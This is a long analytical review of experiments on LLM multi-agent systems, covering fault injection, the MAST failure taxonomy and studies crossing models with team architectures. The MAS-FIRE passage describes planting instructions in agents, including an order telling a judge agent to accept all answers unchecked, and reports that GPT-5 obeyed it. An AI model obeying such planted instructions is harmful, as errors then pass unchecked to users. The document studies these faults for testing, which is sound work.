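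Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often gain little over simple baselines such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. They don't compare their repairs with such a baseline or report token counts for the different versions. ChatDev's gain still counts as architectural, because rules for retrying and stopping are part of the architecture. But it matters to a developer whether the gain came from the reorganisation or from the extra attempts. If it came from the attempts, the developer could keep the old workflow and run it twice.

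The AG2 results are some evidence against extra computation as a general explanation. With GPT-4o, the new prompt, which added no agents, did as well as the new team. With GPT-4, adding agents barely helped.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report token use but don't equalise it, because they regard it as a consequence of each design. The pipeline scored best and used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent agents, so its small lead could come from the extra computation, or from chance. But the orchestrator and the debate also used two to three times as many tokens as the independent agents and scored slightly worse.

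The fairest comparison in the study is between the independent agents and consensus, because they used almost the same number of tokens. Consensus scored 0.022 worse (p = 0.082), which suggests that making agents agree can hurt performance. This is uncertain, however, because the consensus agents probably seldom went much beyond one round. The design averaged 15,100 tokens, while three agents answering once used about 15,400.

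The paper describes a safety limit that ends a run at 12,000 tokens and states that no run reached it. That is hard to reconcile with averages above 15,000 tokens for every design. If the limit did cut discussions short, the poor score came from unfinished discussions, and the study provides little evidence about forced agreement.

### Planting faults on purpose

In a repair experiment, researchers have to infer the fault from which repairs helped. Fault injection avoids this because the tester plants a known fault and measures how far it spreads. Zhou and colleagues used it to damage messages between agents, and point out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In the expenses system, a tester could delete the refund condition from every plan, then compare how often the final program is wrong when the reviewer is given the user's request and when it is not.

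The tester has to decide where to plant the faults. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests choosing the places from a diagram of who controls whom, as in STPA, and using MAST as a list of failures the tests should cover. To see how a fault spreads, the tester needs matching traces from runs with and without the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records both, though users still have to compare them by hand.

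Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems. They either rewrote the agent's prompt so that it would make subtle mistakes or put errors directly into its messages. The tasks were programming, maths, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where messages go one way from agent to agent, by 10.5% in flat systems, where all the agents talk to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and with both kinds of fault.

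The hierarchical systems may have done well for a reason other than hierarchy. In one of them, two agents debate and a judge decides. Only one debater was faulty, so the judge also saw an answer from a sound agent. In the linear systems, only the faulty agent wrote code. A linear system with two coders might limit the damage just as well. Also, only two systems represented each structure, and the paper's conclusion gives different drops for the hierarchical ones, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault.

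Faults near the start of the work did more damage. In MetaGPT, the score on programming problems fell to 22.0 with a faulty product manager and to 26.8 with a faulty coder. This fits the expenses example, where the planner's omission passes through every later step.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in MetaGPT, Table-Critic and Camel. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends doubtful answers back for revision. In Camel, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out to shop on a simulated website. The researchers ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the number of tasks solved with the fault divided by the number solved without it.

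| Planted fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (revision loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust other agents | as low as 0% | 6–71% |
| A contradictory or vague request | at most 14% | 17–41% |

The revision loop limited the damage from bad plans and confused roles much better than the pipeline did. It helped less with defective requests, as expected, because replacing "sort by revenue" with "organise the data appropriately" removes information that no later check can restore.

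The MetaGPT pipeline did handle some faults well. Its agents share a pool of messages, so when the researchers removed important details from one message, other agents could often find them elsewhere. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes under this fault, while Camel kept about 67%. MetaGPT's software also filters out duplicated and misdirected messages, and MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes when the researchers added such messages.

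Each system ran its own benchmark, so these differences may come from the tasks as well as the topologies. The robustness score also makes unreliable systems look fragile, because it attributes every lost success to the planted fault. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, and Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a fault. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would have failed on a second run even without a fault. Rerunning the tasks without faults would have shown how many losses to expect by chance.

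To test the order to trust other agents in Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to accept all answers without checking them, then put errors into the answers. Surprisingly, the system kept 71% of its successes with the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek often ignored it and sent the answers back for revision. Whether the loop limited the damage from this fault therefore depended on the model as well as the design.

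### Planted mistakes and the model's own mistakes

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage in Self-collaboration, a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester. In one repair, they instructed every agent to challenge the work it received. In another, they added an inspector agent to check and correct every message. The table gives the success rates on programming problems.

| | No repair | Both repairs |
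|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Coder with a faulty prompt | 43.3% | 75.0% |
| Errors in the coder's messages | 40.9% | 73.8% |

The repairs recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty prompt, but they added only 0.6 points in the normal system. A likely reason is that agents sharing a model can often correct a mistake that a researcher has planted in one of them. But when the coder fails because the problem is too hard for the model, or because the model learned something false, the inspector will probably fail too, which is the common-cause problem.

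A planted mistake can even improve the result. In one Camel run, the researchers added an obvious bug beside one already in the program. The second agent noticed the new bug and asked for a correction, and this extra round of review produced a program with neither bug.

These results matter for attempts to design resilient systems automatically. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate topologies with high predicted resilience and reported substantial improvements. A topology that resists planted faults won't necessarily reduce ordinary failures, so a developer should measure both.

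Testers can also plant more realistic faults. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests replaying failures from earlier trials. In the expenses system, that would mean testing the reviewer on the coder's own bugs.

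## Experiments that vary architecture and model together

Cemri and colleagues' redesign of the AG2 agent team helped GPT-4o much more than GPT-4. To find out how often a redesign's value depends on the model, researchers need to run several models in several architectures. The largest such experiment is reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Kim and colleagues released in December 2025 and had expanded by April 2026.

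### Why every combination has to run

A crossed design runs every model in every architecture on the same tasks. Four of Kim and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to repair, illustrate what this design adds.

| | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% |

Suppose a developer starts with GPT-5 nano as a single agent and tests one change at a time. Switching to a team adds 30 points, and switching to the stronger model adds 60. Making both changes adds only 55, less than changing the model alone, but the developer could not learn this from the two separate tests. Calculating the interaction effect, which is −35 points here, requires also testing the team with the stronger model. Each of the four combinations covers only 20 tasks, so the interaction has a standard error of about 19 points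 and could be partly chance.

A full grid also lets researchers calculate how much of the variation in success comes from the model and how much from the architecture. The rest comes from interaction between the two or from chance. Kim and colleagues publish every score for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), so anyone can calculate these shares.

| Source of variation in success | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
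|---|---|---|
| Model | 78% | 75% |
| Architecture | 2% | 4% |
| Interaction and chance | 20% | 21% |

On these two benchmarks, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of architecture. But the models range from the weak Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a set of more similar models would have given a smaller share in the top row. Chance alone could explain the bottom row because the cells are small.

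Experiments that vary only one factor can't separate the model's share of the variation in performance from the architecture's. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compares topologies while keeping the model, prompts and stopping rules fixed. This can show that topology matters, but not how its effect compares with the model's. Pooling results from many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tried to divide the variation in such results among models, scaffolds and benchmarks, but it could only weakly estimate the scaffolds' own effect because most scaffolds appeared in only one benchmark.

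### Nine models and five architectures

Kim and colleagues used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team: independent agents, peers, an orchestrator with workers, and a hybrid of the last two. Four benchmarks with all nine models give 180 configurations. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the researchers added two more benchmarks, so these have eight models and 80 configurations, for a total of 260. (The published averages for these two benchmarks also include a ninth model, Gemini 3 Flash.)

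Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also report matched budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per run, but other figures in the paper don't fit a strict match. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in all. Orchestrator teams solved almost the same share of tasks as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

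If the teams did have more computation, their losses are stronger evidence than their gains. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens for questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well as the teams or better. Tran and Kiela point out that a message can't contain more information about the task than the history from which an agent wrote it, so a single agent that makes perfect use of its history should do at least as well as a team on the same budget. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its context, or when the team gets more computation.

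### From +80.8% to −70.0%

The table gives average success for single agents, then for the best and worst teams. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent, not percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Orchestrator (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Peers (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
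| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Peers (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent (+1.7%) | Orchestrator (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

The average change across all the benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, mostly because large gains on financial analysis cancelled large losses on crafting. Without the finance benchmark, the average would be about −15%.

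Kim and colleagues explain the losses on PlanCraft with the example of crafting a diorite wall. A single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe, which requires six blocks of diorite, move the blocks to the crafting grid and craft the wall. In the multi-agent system, the orchestrator assigns one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up the recipe takes a single step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third worker's job is necessary. The rest of the team uses up the budget on messages about a task that was not worth dividing.

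Financial analysis divides more naturally into separate tasks. One worker can study news and regulation while others read company filings and assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. The single agent in the paper's example had to search these sources one at a time and covered each only superficially.

The crafting example clearly shows an architectural cause, because the same model does better alone. But it doesn't explain the worst result, the 70% loss by independent agents, which have no orchestrator to divide the task. Simply joining their outputs may suit a written report better than a sequence of moves in a game. The paper includes no trace that would test this.

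### What "17.2 times" measures

In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of the tasks.

The paper has two measures. Task-level amplification compares the shares of tasks that end in failure:

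A_task = (team's failure rate) / (single agent's failure rate).

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 is from trace-level amplification, which uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work the agents do because of coordination failures. The bottom row of the next table gives the task-level ratio calculated from the paper's overall success rates, which is slightly below the range Kim and colleagues report.

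| | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Task-level, from overall success | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The trace-level value for independent agents is hard to interpret, because these agents never communicate and the paper records no coordination failures for them. It may reflect duplicated work.

Trace-level amplification also did little to explain which configurations succeeded. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 coefficients that relates success to capability, tools and measurements of coordination. The coefficient for trace-level amplification was not significant (p = 0.658), although a term that combines it with single-agent success was (p = 0.022).

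The p-value of 0.658 doesn't show that the spread of errors is harmless. The researchers gave every configuration of an architecture the same values for amplification, overhead, message density, redundancy and efficiency. Together with the number of agents, that makes six numbers to describe five architectures. Many sets of coefficients would then fit the data equally well, so the equation can't separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

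Kim and colleagues also counted kinds of error, which is more informative about what each team does well.

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Result off by more than 5% after accumulated errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omits earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
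| Fails to coordinate | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The orchestrator helped most with omissions, the kind of error that the planner makes in the expenses system. The hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, which suggests that extra message routes can introduce new errors. Even the orchestrator teams didn't solve more tasks overall than single agents. A team can make fewer of these errors and still fail because it runs out of steps.

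### Whether the results hold for any model

Kim and colleagues claim that the effects of coordination follow "model-agnostic principles". They base this on finding that success rises with a model's capability at nearly the same rate in all three model families, whose slopes differ by at most 0.023 within any architecture. They measure capability with the Intelligence Index, a composite of reasoning, knowledge and coding scores.

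Their results on financial analysis look very different from family to family.

| Family | Single agent | Orchestrator | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46.5% | 79.0% | 69.9% | 32.5 |
| Anthropic | 28.0% | 63.6% | 127.5% | 35.6 |
| Google | 28.0% | 74.0% | 164.3% | 46.0 |

Both results can be true because a slope measures how much a better model helps within one architecture, not how far a team outperforms a single agent. The lines for teams and single agents can be parallel in two model families but farther apart in one family than in the other. Relative gains also exaggerate the difference between families because OpenAI's models started from a higher score. In percentage points, the largest gain is about 1.4 times the smallest.

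Each family contributed three models, so the overall orchestrator score should equal the average of these family scores, which is 72.2%, but the paper gives 63.1%. Either some of the numbers are wrong or they cover different sets of runs, so the family scores should be read with some caution.

The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. In all three model families, orchestrators helped with financial analysis, and teams did worse than single agents at crafting. On tasks with smaller effects, even the direction can change with the model. When Kim and colleagues later tested newer models on web research, independent agents did 22.2% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but 11.1% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

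The best team size may also depend on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's peer teams peaked at a smaller size. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), success fell for every model tested as teams grew, with sharp drops beyond 20 agents.

Kim and colleagues also changed the model in only some roles of orchestrator teams on BrowseComp-Plus. In each of the three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored two to five points higher than the reverse. That difference is too small to be sure of with 100 tasks, but a developer who can afford a strong model in only some roles might try it in the workers first. The researchers also suggest that mixing models helps Anthropic's teams, because a Claude Sonnet 3.7 orchestrator with Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 42% and an all-4.5 team scored 32%. However, another table in the paper lists the all-4.5 team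 at 43%, which would remove the benefit.

Tests that run different models in the same set of single-agent scaffolds show a similar mixture of shared and model-specific effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks, with only 15 tasks per combination. The ReAct scaffold was the worst for all three models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 grew from one task in the standard tool-calling scaffold to about three in a scaffold that adds worked examples.

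Architecture can have a small effect on average but a large effect on particular models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured safe behavior rather than task completion, found that the scaffold's average effect explained only 0.5% of the variation in more than 60,000 results. But for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, changing the scaffold moved the score by as much as 47.5 points. The 2% and 4% shares for architecture on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are also averages, so architecture may still matter a lot for a particular model.

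### How a weak prediction can still select the right architecture

Kim and colleagues tested their equation in five rounds, each time fitting it to most of the 260 configurations and predicting the rest. The cross-validated R² is the share of the variation in the held-out results that the equation explains. It was 0.360 with only capability, tool count and agent count, and 0.373 with the full equation, which adds all the coordination measurements and interactions. The gain of 0.013 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation across the five rounds, which was 0.170.

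Yet the researchers report that the full equation identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for capability alone. If the equation predicts 50% success for a single agent and 40% for a team, but the true figures are 80% and 70%, both predictions are 30 points too low. This lowers R², but the equation still selects the better architecture. Much of the variation in success comes from the model and the difficulty of the task, which affect all five architectures. Terms that distinguish the architectures can therefore greatly improve the choice between them while barely raising R².

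The 87% applies to new combinations of elements already in the data. When the researchers held out a PlanCraft configuration, for example, they had already fitted the equation to other PlanCraft runs, in which teams did badly. Google's blog post called these cases "unseen tasks", which makes the test sound harder than it was. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their equation predicts success rates poorly when they leave out a whole benchmark.

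Their test on new models was also less successful than the 87% suggests. They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. All three have an Intelligence Index of 75, so the equation made the same predictions for each.

| Architecture | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
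| Peers | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Orchestrator | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation selected the hybrid every time, but the hybrid was never the best. A developer who used it with GPT-5.2 would have done worse than with a single agent. The equation's predictions were off by 7.7 points on average. Predicting the average, 42%, in every case would have been off by only 4.6 points, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

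### Whether teams help less as single agents improve

Of the three new models, Gemini 3.0 Flash had the lowest single-agent score and gained the most from its best team (41.2%), while GPT-5.2 had the highest score and gained the least (6.7%). This fits Kim and colleagues' main conclusion that coordination helps when a single agent does badly and stops helping once that agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, the journal version of their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, takes its title from this conclusion.

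The 45% comes from the fitted equation. If P is single-agent success, measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P.

This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. The 0.040 estimate is not reliably different from zero (p = 0.487), so the exact threshold is very uncertain.

The 0.236 coefficient, which makes gains shrink as P rises, has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent. Configurations on the same benchmark tend to have similar results, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105. Kim and colleagues still call the shrinking gains their most robust finding, because the coefficient of single-agent success by itself remains significant after the correction. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that success is generally higher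 on tasks where single agents do well, which would be true even if teams gained equally on every task.

They also checked the 45% rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of them. But they compared the single agent with the best of four teams. In small samples, at least one team would come out ahead by luck most of the time, even if all five architectures were equally good. When the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases, including all seven at or above 45% but only six of the nine below it.

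There is a further trap in comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score, as Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score. If a single agent is unlucky, its score is too low and the team's gain is too high. Gains will therefore seem to shrink as scores rise even when they don't. If λ is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences, and β is the true slope, researchers will on average measure

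λβ − (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.8 and no true effect, the measured slope is −0.2, so the team's gain would appear to fall by 2 points for every 10-point increase in single-agent success.

Kim and colleagues' published scores allow a rough check. On SWE-bench, the slope for the average team is −0.52, and chance in 20-task samples would produce only about −0.13. On Terminal-Bench, the slope is −0.44, but chance would produce about −0.36. The SWE-bench result therefore looks mostly real, while the Terminal-Bench result could be largely due to chance. The argument is also plausible because a single agent that already succeeds on 90% of tasks leaves at most 10 points for a team to gain.

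### A test with simulated customers

Few groups can repeat an experiment as large as Kim and colleagues'. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes large comparisons with matched budgets as too expensive for academic researchers. Yang and Shi kept their model costs to about $516 by testing only one kind of team. They tested whether the 45% rule also applies to customer service rather than repeating the original experiment.

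The experiment used τ²-bench, in which another language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. Each team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a third agent that advised on company policy. The researchers set out their plan in advance and ran six models. Each team could write up to four times as many tokens as its model typically needed when working as a single agent.

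In the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' main technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule predicted that the team would do better in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. The rule was right in 10 of the 12 combinations to which it clearly applied, but the much simpler rule "always use a single agent" was also right in those 10.

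The size of the loss depended greatly on the model, as the telecom results show.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Team runs that exhausted their budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The same change of architecture lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 11 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 81. The budget rule may explain part of the difference. Gemini 3 Flash wrote far less than GPT-5 mini when working alone, so its team had a much lower token limit, which the orchestrator's planning could more easily use up. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its team matched the single agent's score but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's team still scored 10 points below the single agent without a limit.

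The team also had a design fault. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out exactly as written only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change a record. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against orchestrators in customer service generally.

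The experiment included a useful control, a single agent that planned and reviewed each action under the same token limit as the team. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the telecom tasks, this agent succeeded in 36% of runs, about the same as the ordinary single agent's 34% and three times the team's 12%. The team therefore did worse either because the work was divided among agents or because the planning agent couldn't see the tool descriptions, not because of the extra planning. Rerunning the repaired team could distinguish between these two causes.

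## Which failure modes persist when the model changes

The crossed experiments measured how often each combination of model and architecture succeeded. A developer who changes the model also needs to know how the change affects each kind of failure.

The claim that failures persist with a better model can mean that the system still fails sometimes, that it fails in the same ways, or that each failure mode is as common as before. The first is easy to confirm, because hardly any system succeeds at every task. Testing the other two requires traces from several models in the same architecture, all labelled by the same method, and few such sets of traces exist.

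### Two open models in ChatDev and MetaGPT

Cemri and colleagues ran two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. Each of the four combinations produced 100 traces on programming tasks, and the o1 annotator marked which of the 14 MAST modes appeared in each trace. The table gives the number of labels per 100 traces.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
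|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 45 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 50 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 16 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
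| 2.4 Information withholding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| **Total** | **801** | **293** | **580** | **213** |

Switching from CodeLlama to Qwen reduces the number of labels from 801 to 293 in ChatDev (508 fewer) and from 580 to 213 in MetaGPT (367 fewer), an average reduction of 437.5. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT removes 221 labels with CodeLlama and 80 with Qwen, an average of 150.5. By this measure, changing the model has almost three times the effect of changing the framework. The interaction effect is 141, the number of additional labels that switching to Qwen removes in ChatDev compared with MetaGPT.

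The totals understate the framework's effect because MetaGPT has fewer labels than ChatDev for some modes and more for others, and these differences partly cancel. Summing the absolute changes across modes gives an average of 285.5 for the framework and 458.5 for the model, so by this measure the model's effect is only 1.6 times as large.

Failures to stop at the right time show this cancellation most clearly. With Qwen, ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs, compared with 3 for MetaGPT's agents. But MetaGPT had 47 runs that terminated prematurely, while ChatDev had 1.

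Most failure modes appear with both CodeLlama and Qwen, with 13 of the 14 doing so in ChatDev and 10 in MetaGPT. In MetaGPT, three modes that appear with CodeLlama don't appear with Qwen, including task derailment, which falls from 57 runs to none. These counts are inexact because four of Qwen's entries are based on a single label each, which could easily be an annotator's mistake, and because a mode with a true rate of 2% has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

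Failure rates mostly change with the model, and which ones hold steady depends on the architecture around it. In ChatDev, step repetition and missed stopping conditions are about as common with either model, but in MetaGPT both fall steeply with Qwen. Incomplete verification (55 and 51) and reasoning-action mismatch (18 and 16) hold steady in MetaGPT but fall by 51 and 73 in ChatDev. Only information withholding, which hardly ever appears, keeps roughly the same rate across models in both frameworks.

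The missed stopping conditions in ChatDev seem to have an architectural cause, since changing the model barely reduces them, while changing the framework almost eliminates them with Qwen. ChatDev's fixed phases and ten-round limit may lead even a good model to continue after the work is done. With CodeLlama, however, MetaGPT has the problem in 76 runs, so avoiding it also requires a good enough model.

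The large model effect partly reflects the choice of models. CodeLlama has 7 billion parameters to Qwen's 32 billion, and CodeLlama's ChatDev runs averaged eight of the 14 failure modes each. Two similar models would probably differ much less. Another language model assigned all the labels, and Cemri and colleagues had compared its labels with human ones only on traces from other models. Nobody checked by hand whether these 400 programs worked, so the table counts missteps but doesn't show how many runs failed.

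### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT

Cemri and colleagues also compared two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 100 programming tasks in MetaGPT. GPT-4o had 39% fewer labels for system design issues and substantially fewer for inter-agent misalignment. Both models had many verification failures, and GPT-4o had only slightly fewer.

GPT-4o may do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT because it is better at following instructions or at judging what other agents need. The prompts could also explain the difference. MetaGPT dates from 2023, well before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its prompts may suit OpenAI's models better.

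Verification problems are the best candidate for a failure that persists in MetaGPT, because they were common with all four models. But a category can persist while the failures inside it change. CodeLlama and Qwen had similar totals (137 and 130 labels), yet incorrect verification fell from 56 with CodeLlama to 32 with Qwen, and premature termination rose from 26 to 47. Only incomplete verification stayed about the same.

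The rise in premature termination is probably too large to be due to chance. CodeLlama's agents often failed to notice that they should stop, which may have given them fewer chances to stop too early. A better model can fix one failure and so expose another that was already possible.

The choice of tasks also affects the number of labels. Cemri and colleagues report an average of 2.23 labels per run for AG2 on grade-school maths, 2.67 on the knowledge test MMLU, and 3.07 on Olympiad problems. They state that they used GPT-4o for all three, but their list of traces shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of the grade-school runs and GPT-4o-mini for MMLU. If the comparison used those traces, part of the difference comes from the models.

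### Different models' typical wrong answers

*MAESTRO*, from January 2026, found that models fail in recognisably different ways. It tested six small models from Google and OpenAI in three question-answering architectures. CRAG retrieves documents and grades them before answering, Plan-and-Execute makes a plan and revises it as it works, and LATS searches through alternative next steps.

The failure categories describe what was wrong with the output. Across the experiments, 47.6% of failures were missing or vague answers, 27.7% were wrong facts, and 16.0% were empty answers. Crashes and timeouts made up about 8%. Around three quarters of the failures were silent, meaning the system returned something that looked like an answer and gave no error message.

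Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly gave answers that lacked necessary detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete, confident answers that were wrong. A developer who replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4o-mini might get fewer blank answers and more false ones. For a medical or legal service, that could be worse even if the success rate stayed the same.

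These signatures partly depend on which model classifies the failures. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, was the judge during the runs. Three other models later classified the final responses, using the correct answers and the same list of categories, but often chose different categories. When a system apologised and explained that its tools couldn't answer the question, GPT-OSS-120B classified the response as an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact. Since empty answers are Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's supposed signature, a different judge could make that model look much less distinctive.

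A judge can also miss a failure if it doesn't see how the run ended. In some Plan-and-Execute runs, one agent found the right answer, but the agent that revises the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge that reads only the text may see the right answer and count the run as a success.

Upgrading the model didn't reliably improve accuracy in *MAESTRO*. GPT-5 mini had the highest median accuracy at 81%, but the older GPT-4o-mini had 71% and GPT-5 nano only 65%. GPT-4o-mini's average was only 48%, however, because it did very badly in some set-ups. All six models were small and cheap, so these results are weak evidence of how a large model would perform.

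Architectures may also have characteristic failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov matched individual failures from their forecasting experiment to MAST categories. When the debate abandoned a correct minority view, they classed it as a communication failure, and when the pipeline was confident without support, they classed it as inadequate checking. They conclude from such matches that developers could feasibly predict a design's failure modes from its specification. However, each match rests on a single question, and every design ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether these characteristic failures would persist with a different model.

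### One diagnostic agent on three models

IBM's research on agents that find the causes of computer outages provides a better test of the same modes on different models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reported the results in January 2026, and Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave further details a month later in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. They applied MAST to 310 traces from one agent design running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The design used a single agent working with tools, so the results provide little evidence about failures between agents.

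| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causes found, on average | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Even within one design, some failure modes persist across models much more than others. Incorrect verification is common in all three models' failed runs, but with Gemini, loss of history disappears and reasoning-action mismatch falls to 31%, from over 90% with the two weaker models.

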